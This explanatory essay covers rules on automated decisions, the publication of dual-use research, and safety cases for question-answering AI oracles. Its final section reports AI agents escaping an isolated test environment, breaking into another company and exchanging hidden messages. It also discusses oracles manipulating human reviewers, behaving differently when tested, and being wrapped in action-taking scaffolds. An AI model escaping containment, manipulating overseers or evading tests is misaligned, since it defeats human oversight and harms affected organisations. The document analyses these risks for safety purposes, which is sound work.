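Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organization may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

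SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions, which is also the usual defense of an oracle.

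The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. Banks might still refuse a person with a good score for other reasons. In the model's terms, *f* was close to 1 for bad scores and lower for good ones.

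The Court also worried about a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it. In a 2025 case about a phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula alone is not enough.

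This approach is closer than *Vartuli* to what a safety assessor needs, because it depends on what recipients do. However, the Court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. The same score may be a decision at one bank and only information at another, and the company that produced it may not know which. A developer who sells an oracle to a thousand hospitals would have the same difficulty.

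The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) says the package is meant to cut companies' compliance costs. The revised article would list the situations in which organizations may fully automate a decision. A company could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. People would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

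None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that negotiations between the EU institutions come next. In mid-November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. For now, Article 22 applies in its original form, as the Court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

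### Advice that a doctor can check

American medical law contains the most detailed account of what a recipient needs in order to decide. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises doctors from the legal definition of a medical device, which means that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
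2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, because the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

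The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device, and the developer may have to satisfy the FDA before selling it.

The FDA recommends that developers identify the information their software uses and describe in plain language how they built and tested it, so that doctors can independently review its recommendations. The doctor should also see how the recommendation applies to the patient and whether any expected data is missing. Developers should put the most important information first, since a doctor given too much information may not read any of it.

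In two of the FDA's examples, the result depends on what the software discloses. Software that ranks cancer drugs can meet the review criterion if it gives the doctor the full reports of the studies it relies on and identifies those that best match the patient. Software that ranks depression treatments in a similar way is a device if it withholds the full reports and doesn't identify the closest studies, even though its advice might be equally good.

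The FDA also considers how urgent a decision is because, in its view, a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review anything, and urgency makes people rely more on automated suggestions. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from routine information may escape device regulation in practice, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours does not. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also counts as a device.

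Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that not every prediction about the next 24 hours would fail, and that software built on a large language model could meet the review criterion if it let the doctor review the basis for its advice. This may be hard to show, because even when a model cites a guideline, the doctor can't easily tell whether the guideline led to the recommendation or the model found it afterwards.

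The FDA normally treats software that gives one specific instruction as a device, because the doctor should receive options. In its 2026 guidance, the agency says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers therefore don't have to pad a list with bad treatments. But if the software wrongly concludes that there is only one appropriate option, the doctor sees no alternative that might reveal the mistake.

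### How the rules compare

| Rule | Recipient | When the recipient decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vartuli* | A customer who receives trading signals | The customer treats a signal as advice and may reject it | Advertisements and the seller's instructions |
| *Lowe* and *Taucher* | A reader or software buyer | The publisher gives everyone the same advice and leaves each customer to act on it | Whether the publisher advises customers individually or trades for them |
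| Article 22 after SCHUFA | A lender or other organization that receives a score | The organization does not draw strongly on the score | How often the result follows the score, and what any human reviewer contributes |
| The FDA's review criterion | A doctor or other health care professional | The professional can review the basis for the advice and use their own judgment | Labels, disclosed data and studies, the time available, and sometimes tests with users |

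A developer could satisfy one of these rules and fail another. Under *Taucher*, a newsletter publisher who tells every subscriber to sell tomorrow leaves the decision to them, even without giving reasons, but software that gave a doctor instructions without reasons would be a device.

### The hospital's four answers

Suppose a state required companies to register before selling staffing advice to hospitals. The company behind the oracle could argue that the statistic and the forecast are information, and it would probably win. But if it had advertised the forecast as a number that managers should staff by without question, the state could argue from *Vartuli* that even the forecast was a command, although its wording had not changed.

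If the company sold the same forty steps to every hospital, the plan would resemble the publications in *Taucher*. A plan based on one hospital's contracts and staff is closer to a professional's advice. Under *Corley*, the script would be partly speech and partly a working tool, so the state could regulate its effects on the staffing system more easily than what a programmer might learn from reading it.

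Article 22 protects individuals, so calculating an average waiting time would not trigger it. The script might, because it assigns named nurses to shifts. Moving someone's shift once is probably too minor to count, but eight weeks of nights could affect a nurse significantly. A manager who runs the script without being able to read it adds little human judgment. If an outside company ranked the nurses for dismissal and the hospital nearly always followed the ranking, the ranking itself could be the automated decision.

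The FDA's criteria do not cover rotas, since moving a nurse does not diagnose or treat anyone. Applied by analogy, they still show what was wrong with the answer about Saturday night. The FDA recommends basing advice on all material information, and this answer left out how badly injured the Saturday patients were. A manager who had seen that figure might have kept the nurses. The other rules would have done little to protect the patient who died, because the manager was free to reject the answer and the answer decided nothing about a particular person.

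### When nobody reviews

One objection to these rules is that a right to review does little good if nobody uses it. This applies especially to the FDA's criterion, which concerns what the developer intends and enables. If the software offers a doctor the full reports of twelve studies, its label can't make the doctor open any of them. At the March briefing, somebody asked what testing would show that doctors can review advice independently. The FDA official replied that the agency had no specific recommendations but might ask a developer for test results if it had doubts.

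Even doctors who do look may not be protected, as the dermatology experiment showed. The right to human intervention under Article 22 is also weak, because the person must usually ask for it, and someone who doesn't know that a score caused the refusal has little reason to ask.

European data protection authorities anticipated part of the objection in their 2018 guidelines. Under these guidelines, an organization can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had cut off several drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

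A hospital could look for the same problem in its own records. Suppose the senior nurse has approved all 500 proposed changes to the rota. If one proposal in a hundred was dangerous and the nurse caught half of those, the chance of no refusals would be 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%. The record suggests that either fewer than one in a hundred of the oracle's proposals are dangerous or the nurse is catching fewer than half of the dangerous ones. Counting refusals can't show which, and it would make a nurse who refused one proposal in ten at random look more diligent than one who read them all.

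The hospital could find out by occasionally inserting a proposal it knows is dangerous, and canceling it if the nurse approves it. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays. This directly measures *f* for bad advice, at least for the kinds that the testers think of.

A reviewer can also protect other people's patients, contrary to an assumption behind the objection. If a thousand hospitals use the same software, one pharmacist who reads the studies behind a recommendation and finds a mistake can help all of them, as long as the developer corrects it. This requires the developer to disclose the studies to everybody, including the many people who will never read them.

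## What scientists publish when findings can be misused

Publishing openly lets one careful pharmacist protect patients at other hospitals, but it also helps readers who mean harm, and one such reader may be enough to cause it. Scientists and editors in a few fields have therefore had to decide when publishing a true finding is a dangerous act, even if the author only wants to inform people.

Dual-use research is research whose findings can be used for good or harm. The rules for it mostly don't depend on the author's motives. Unlike the judges in *Rice*, an editor who receives a worrying paper about a virus normally assumes that the authors mean well and asks what a stranger could do with the paper.

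### A magazine explains the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 to stop it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Morland had relied on unclassified material and interviews, with no access to secret documents. He thought official secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

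In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the government argued that facts from public sources could become dangerous when somebody collected them and worked out how they fitted together. Judge Warren (1979) accepted that the magazine's article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He said that ruling wrongly against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, while ruling wrongly against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (Time, *A judge uses "prior restraint"*). He barred publication while the case continued.

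Warren compared how bad each mistake would be, but not how likely. A small chance of a catastrophe can outweigh a certain but modest harm, but someone has to estimate that chance. Otherwise, the same reasoning could justify suppressing a lot of ordinary physics.

The ban lasted about six months and achieved little, because a second person could assemble the same facts. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

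### Open unless classified

American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the start, but most science is open by default. President Reagan's directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), covers federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The White House (1985) promised that the products of such research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

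If national security required the government to control a finding, it would mainly do so by classifying it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that academics were relieved but argues that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

The rule is clear, but it offers only two options. A paper is either unclassified and open to anyone, or classified and open only to people with security clearances. This suits a weapons laboratory better than a university biology department, where many researchers have no clearance and may not realize that a result is dangerous until the experiment is over.

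Biologists took up the problem in earnest after someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians in 2001, killing five people. In 2003 a group of journal editors agreed that they would sometimes ask authors to change a paper, or decline to publish it, if the potential harm outweighed the benefit to society. In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The Fink report listed seven kinds of experiment that institutions should review before the work begins, such as experiments that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. It left decisions about publication to scientists and journals, and proposed a national board to advise them.

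The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In testimony to a Senate committee, Parker (2024) traces the current American system from the Fink report through the board to the later federal policies.

### Two papers on bird flu

The NSABB faced its hardest case in the autumn of 2011. The H5N1 strain of bird flu seldom infected people, but it had killed 59% of those known to have caught it. Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

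In December the board recommended unanimously that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members gave their reasons in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the possible harm to be unusually large and greater than the benefit of full publication. They argued that governments could prepare for a pandemic once they knew the virus might adapt to mammals, without needing the methods. The members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The board had also worried that the viruses might escape by accident, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service.

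In January flu researchers agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days. In February the two teams presented new data at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, and the WHO then advised full publication. Both teams revised their papers. The board met again on March 29 and 30 and reversed itself. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes.

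The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the arguments on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near future, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and other animals. And they feared other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to withhold useful health information.

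The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's modified viruses spread between ferrets and were about as harmful as the natural strain, so the paper would be directly useful to an attacker. They also doubted that defenders could use it soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread. Also, if wild viruses evolved by other routes, the laboratory mutations would distract people from the ones that mattered.

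Most of this disagreement was about facts. Both sides accepted that the board should limit publication of a paper that could be directly misused to threaten public health in the near future, but they differed on whether this one could. Kawaoka similarly said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board reversed itself because it had come to understand the work's value for public health. Better evidence might have settled the vote, which a better rule probably would not have done.

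The board also lacked a practical alternative. In December the government had said it was working on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, but by March it had no such system, and the board described the legal questions as complex. Redaction would therefore have kept the details from health officials in the countries where the virus was circulating, as well as from attackers. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export license.

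By the time anyone debated censorship, peer reviewers had read both manuscripts and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The board concluded that institutions should look for such problems early in a project.

### American policy since 2024

Federal policies in 2012, 2014 and 2017 moved reviews to an earlier stage. In May 2024, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* replaced them. It gave researchers a duty to communicate risky results responsibly from the start of a project onwards, and it also called free and open communication vital to science. Universities had a year to prepare for the new policy.

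On May 5, 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. Gain-of-function research alters a germ in ways that make it, for example, more infectious or harmful, often to learn how it might evolve. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) studied biosafety staff's views of the abandoned policy and found complaints that it was ambiguous.

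The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on July 20, 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a germ that resists treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must review projects that might come close to meeting that description. It may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is outside the rules, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

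The policy is much less demanding of journals. They "should consider" review procedures for such papers, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. According to a summary by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, the government does not intend to impede publication. However, the policy's definition of serious consequences includes "an information hazard", so a project could apparently lose its funding partly because of what people would learn from its results. The main control has moved from the manuscript to the grant, which avoids redaction by preventing the study, along with anything people could have learned from it.

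Microbiologists have objected on those grounds. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk banning work that helps prevent and treat disease. Even some scientists who favor tighter rules fear the wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

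The policy largely exempts computer-based research. It applies when somebody proposes to make a germ that a computer designed, but it does not prohibit the design work unless a foreign person, institution or country of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will convene a group to monitor AI in biology but has not banned its use in hazardous projects. The prohibition would therefore not cover a private company's chatbot that answers a question about viruses.

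Under the policy, funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue the guidance and the new review system is in place.

### Bostrom's information hazards

The phrase "information hazard" comes from Bostrom, who published a typology of such hazards in 2011. He defined one as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom first sorted these hazards by how the information reaches people:

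- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint or the genome of a deadly virus.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The thought that splitting atoms could power a bomb was dangerous before anyone knew how to build one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public, because a person looking for ways to do harm has too many possibilities to examine.
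- A template hazard comes from an example that others may copy.
- A signaling hazard comes from what a statement or action reveals about the person behind it.
- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of presentation, as when a vivid description has an effect on readers that a dry one would not.

He then sorted them by the kind of harm, and in many of his examples no one intends harm. Someone who reveals the end of a film spoils it. If customers learn from genetic tests which diseases they will get, but insurers do not, the insurance market may collapse.

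The typology helps explain why the bird flu case was so awkward. The board first recommended removing the methods, to deal with a data hazard. The idea that the virus could adapt to mammals had to stay because it was also the warning. Meanwhile, the public argument over censorship gave the papers far more attention than they would otherwise have had.

Some evidence suggests that attention hazards matter, even though the information is already available. The journalist Alan Cullison obtained a computer that al-Qaeda had used in Kabul. It contained a memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's deputy leader, said that al-Qaeda had noticed biological and chemical weapons only after its enemies repeatedly warned how easy these weapons were to make.

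### What reviewers weigh

A reviewer first needs to know how much a paper adds to what readers can already find. Uplift trials measure the same thing for a chatbot's answers. In the *Progressive* case, Hansen's letter suggested that the article added less than the government feared.

Specific information is usually more dangerous than general information, which is why the board tried to separate the flu papers' methods from their conclusions. A reviewer also has to consider who could act on the details. If a method requires a national laboratory, the main worry is governments, which may already have the knowledge. Many more people could misuse a method that a single graduate student could follow.

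A paper that can be misused may also help defenders, but only if they can act on it in time. This was the dissenters' best argument about bird flu, because a list of mutations is of little help to a country that does not test its poultry.

Wrongly withholding a paper is easier to correct than wrongly publishing one, because a journal can publish the paper later but can't take back the copies people already have. This is a reason to wait when in doubt, though waiting can also do permanent harm if an epidemic has already started.

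*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) turns these judgments into a procedure for a research center at RAND, a policy institute. Before, during and after a project, researchers describe the dangerous information, who might use it and what good it could do. They score the likelihood and severity of misuse from 1 to 5. The two scores place the project on a grid with four possible outcomes: publish normally, publish without the hazardous parts, share the results only with people who need them, or don't do the research. A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity, for example, would be published without its methods or sensitive data.

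Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid works badly for unlikely disasters because its lowest likelihood band includes both a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance. For a disaster that would kill a million people, those chances mean 100 and 10,000 expected deaths, yet both would get the same score. They recommend more direct calculation in such cases, which is sensible, although nobody has good data on probabilities that small.

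A careful procedure at one institution also can't prevent others from publishing. Suppose that five laboratories make the same dangerous discovery, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. They recommend that people in this position give more weight to the others' judgment, which is harder if they can't discuss the discovery without revealing it.

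### Between publishing and silence

Redaction is the simplest compromise. It works when the missing part is hard to reconstruct, but experts can often fill the gap once they know that a result is possible. Redaction also makes it harder for honest scientists to check the work.

Delay is more useful when somebody can repair the weakness in the meantime. Software researchers routinely delay publication for this reason, a practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software and sets a deadline for publication, which gives the company a reason not to ignore the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. If the company fixes the flaw within that time, the team generally waits another 30 days for users to install the fix.

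The hospital could do the same with its table of understaffed hours, by moving the drug cupboard or changing the guards' rounds before publishing the table. This is harder in biology, because no company can issue an update for the human immune system, and a new vaccine takes months at best to develop and distribute.

A third option is to give the full details only to vetted readers. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues about the software that DNA manufacturers use to check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous. The researchers found that the software could miss harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They told the software's developers and government officials first, and spent months helping to improve the checks. The updated software caught on average about 97% of the designs that the researchers thought most likely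 to work.

The published paper reports the weakness and the repair, but leaves out the sensitive data and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, holds this material and checks who applicants are, where they work and what they want it for. The NSABB called for a similar system in 2012.

Vetted access has drawbacks too. A scientist at a famous university will probably pass the check more easily than an equally honest one at a small institute abroad. Vetted readers can also leak information, and one of the experts whom Atanda and colleagues consulted said it is very hard to control even after a researcher shares it only with the government. The repaired software also protects no one if a company doesn't use it. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI explains that the latest American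 screening rules cover only federally funded science, and urges Congress to cover other customers.

AI companies have adapted these ideas into staged release, giving a model to a few users before the rest. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version, while it looked for signs of misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, to a limited group of companies and organizations that maintain important software. These organizations could then fix flaws before models with similar abilities became widely available.

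Staged release resembles coordinated disclosure, except that early users receive an ability rather than a report of one flaw. A company can also reverse a staged release more easily than a publication, as long as the model runs only on the company's computers. If people can download the model, they can keep their copies whatever the company later decides.

### The case for openness

In January 2020 Chinese and Australian scientists posted the genome of a new coronavirus online. The genome of a dangerous virus is a data hazard by Bostrom's definition. Within days, researchers in several countries were using it to design tests and vaccines. If a committee had taken two months to vet each reader, the delay would have caused many more deaths than the vetting was likely to prevent.

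The example also shows a general advantage of openness, since nobody knows in advance who will make good use of a finding. Reviewers can imagine an attacker fairly easily, but they can't list all the doctors, engineers and students who might build on the work. This makes the harm from secrecy easy to underestimate. People may be able to trace the harm from misuse back to a published paper, but they can't identify a treatment that an unpublished one would have inspired.

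Open papers, including those on safety, are also more reliable because other scientists can repeat the experiments and find mistakes. Secrecy can also keep out help. For example, a hospital that keeps its security problems secret may never hear from a nurse who knows how to solve them.

A lack of knowledge is often not what stops an attacker. Atanda and colleagues cite al-Qaeda as an example of the danger of open publication, because the group planned an anthrax program after its leaders read Western scientific literature. But the program never produced an attack, which supports the view that materials and practical skill are the more important barriers.

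These arguments are strong for most research, and the 1985 directive rightly made openness the default. The arguments are weaker when an attacker could act faster than any defender and the harm would be very large. Releasing the coronavirus genome was an easy decision because the virus was already spreading and defenders needed the information immediately. Defenders have much less reason to hurry when a virus exists only in a laboratory.

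### One text for everyone, or a new text for each asker

AI developers face many of the same choices as editors, and companies already sort subjects by how dangerous a detailed answer would be. But the considerations reviewers weigh apply differently when a machine writes the text on request.

| What reviewers weigh | A journal | An oracle |
|---|---|---|
| How new the information is | Editors compare a manuscript with earlier papers | Every fact may be public while the combination is new |
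| How specific it is | The level of detail is fixed once the paper appears | The asker can request more detail, or help when something fails |
| Who can use it | Editors must consider every possible reader | The asker may reveal their purpose, or lie about it |
| Whether defenders gain | Attackers and defenders read the same text | A verified defender can receive a fuller answer |
| Whether anyone can undo the release | Nobody can recall the copies | The developer can change later answers, but not earlier ones |

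The ability to combine facts is probably the most important difference. Morland needed months to collect public information about the hydrogen bomb, and few people had the patience or background to do it. An oracle could combine facts from hundreds of papers in a minute, for anyone who asked. Each of those papers may have passed review because it was harmless on its own, and no editor considered the combination. A developer who argues that an answer is safe because the information is already public has therefore shown only that each fact is safe on its own.

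An asker can also hide a dangerous project by dividing it into twenty innocent-looking questions and putting them to several oracles, whereas an editor sees a whole manuscript. Reviewing whole conversations helps when the questions all go to one oracle, but not when they are spread across several. The unilateralist's curse also applies, because refusals by four companies do little good if a fifth answers.

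Screening questions to an oracle also takes far more decisions than screening papers. A journal can send one worrying paper to five experts and wait a month for their opinions. Suppose an oracle answers 50 million questions a day, of which one in a million is dangerous. A filter that stops 98% of the dangerous questions and wrongly refuses only 0.1% of the harmless ones would stop 49 dangerous questions and let one through. It would also refuse about 50,000 harmless questions, or roughly a thousand for each dangerous one stopped, including some from nurses and virologists who need the answers for their work.

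An oracle does have one clear advantage over a journal, because it can treat its readers differently. It could explain to anyone how vaccines work, and reserve technical detail for people whose identity and employer someone has checked. *Science* used this kind of tiered access for data files in 2025. With tiered answers, the filter would turn away far fewer honest experts, but the developer couldn't rely only on what users type about themselves.

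Experts can't review each answer in advance, but a panel of biologists, for example, could decide which topics need limits and how much detail is acceptable in each, then test the oracle with combinations of questions that worry them. They would need to repeat the tests with each new model, because a better model may draw a dangerous conclusion from facts that an earlier one could not connect. If an oracle discovers a weakness that somebody can repair, the developer could follow the practice of software researchers and inform the people responsible before letting the oracle explain it to anyone else.

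None of this keeps an answer private after the oracle gives it. A vetted virologist may paste a detailed answer into a public forum to settle an argument. The answer is then published, with permanent copies and unknown readers, but no editor has considered whether those readers should have it.

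## Safety cases for systems that only answer questions

Nobody can recall an answer once a user has pasted it into a public forum, so the developer of an oracle has to make a safety case beforehand. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted them.

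*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope covers who will use the system and how, for example twelve hospital managers asking an oracle about staffing. The objectives set how safe the system must be. In the paper's example, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

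A safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk this because they mostly base their safety arguments on tests of a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design as well as testing the finished aircraft. This criticism especially applies to an oracle, since whether it chooses answers for their effects depends on how its developer trained it.

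A safety case for the hospital's oracle needs five claims: that it can affect the world only through its answers, that it doesn't choose those answers for their effects, that no permitted answer gives dangerous uplift, that recipients still exercise real judgment, and that nobody connects it to a scaffold that acts.

### Answers are its only channel

The hospital can support this claim with network logs, an inspection of the computer, and an inventory of everything that reads the oracle's output. One connection missing from the inventory is enough to defeat the claim.

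OpenAI had a failure of this kind in 2026 while testing AI agents on cybersecurity exercises in a supposedly isolated environment. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service that installed software packages, reached the public internet, and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents in separate test sessions had also been using the package service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

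An oracle without tools could not have broken out in the same way, but notes like these are a risk for oracles too. Suppose the hospital saves the oracle's answers in a folder, and the oracle searches that folder when it answers later questions. Resetting the oracle after every question would then no longer stop it from spreading a plan over many answers, because an old answer could contain instructions for a later session. The inventory therefore has to include the folder, even though it looks like a harmless archive.

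### Answers are not selected for their effects

Most of the evidence for this claim has to come from training records. Auditors would look for any stage at which the developer rewarded answers for pleasing people, or kept one version of the model because its users came back more often. A single such stage would make the claim false as worded. Most chatbots on the market would not meet this standard, because their developers trained them on raters' preferences.

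The oracle's answers can also defeat the claim, for example if its errors consistently favor hiring. Finding no such pattern is weaker evidence for the claim, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

A developer might argue instead that the oracle cannot manipulate anyone. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that this argument will fail for sufficiently advanced systems. Developers would then have to show that a system able to manipulate people would not do so. The argument may already fail for persuasion by text, since AI has out-argued champion debaters.

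### No permitted answer gives dangerous uplift

The word "permitted" means that this claim covers the model together with its filters and any tiered access. Uplift trials can support the claim if they include skilled people as well as novices. Specialists should also try to assemble something dangerous from the answers to harmless-looking questions. If they succeed even once, the claim is false. A new way past the filter would also defeat the claim, as would a customer who can download the model and remove the filter.

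People also learn to get more out of a model after its release. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore leaves a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding. Once the improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

### Recipients keep real judgment

The main evidence for this claim is the hospital's test with planted bad proposals. If the senior nurse approves most of them, the claim fails. It may also fail later without anyone noticing, if the number of proposals doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same.

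This claim depends on the claim about selection. An oracle that selects answers for their effects might try to win the nurse over, which the people who wrote the planted proposals did not do. Suppose that auditors see a 5% chance that the oracle selects answers this way, and that the nurse misses 10% of the planted proposals. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance that the oracle has such an aim and that a given harmful plan gets past the nurse. But if a manipulative oracle could get its plans approved 80% of the time, the correct figure is 4%.

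Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about safety techniques in general. If ten techniques each fail independently 10% of the time, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, using ten is no better than using one.

### Nobody connects it to a scaffold that acts

A single hospital can support this claim fairly well by restricting access to the oracle and looking for questions that arrive faster than anyone could type them. The developer of a public oracle has little hope of supporting it, because turning an oracle into an agent takes so little work.

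Yoshua Bengio described how a program could use an oracle to choose actions in a 2026 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. The program asks the oracle how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal, then picks the action with the highest probability. For a forty-step plan with three options at each step, a program that settled one step at a time would need only 120 questions. Restricting the oracle to probabilities would therefore not prevent a program from using it to choose actions.

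If a customer builds such a program, the claims about channels and human judgment also fail for that customer, because the program gives the oracle a new way to affect the world and removes the person who might have objected. A developer with many customers should assume that some will do this and check whether the rest of the safety case still holds.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

The claim about uplift covers every permitted answer, but testers can check only a sample. Suppose they examine 10,000 answers and find no harmful ones. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the oracle gives ten million answers a day, up to about 3,000 of them could be harmful.

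The true number of harmful answers might be zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the upper limit to one harmful answer a day, the testers would need to run about 30 million test questions without getting a harmful answer. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask, which isn't true of an attacker who rewords a question until the filter lets it through.

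Testing is even less able to show that a system meets Buhl and colleagues' objective of a one in ten million chance of disaster per year. Showing this from experience alone would take about 30 million years of use without a disaster, where each copy in similar use adds one year per calendar year. A developer who wants to support such a low figure needs an argument for why the system would not cause the disaster.

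### How company frameworks treat answers and actions

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which are general plans for all their models. Buhl and colleagues explain that frameworks typically name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and list the protections a model needs once it crosses one. Staying below every threshold is not enough for a safety case, because the developer must also explain why models below the thresholds are safe. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks.

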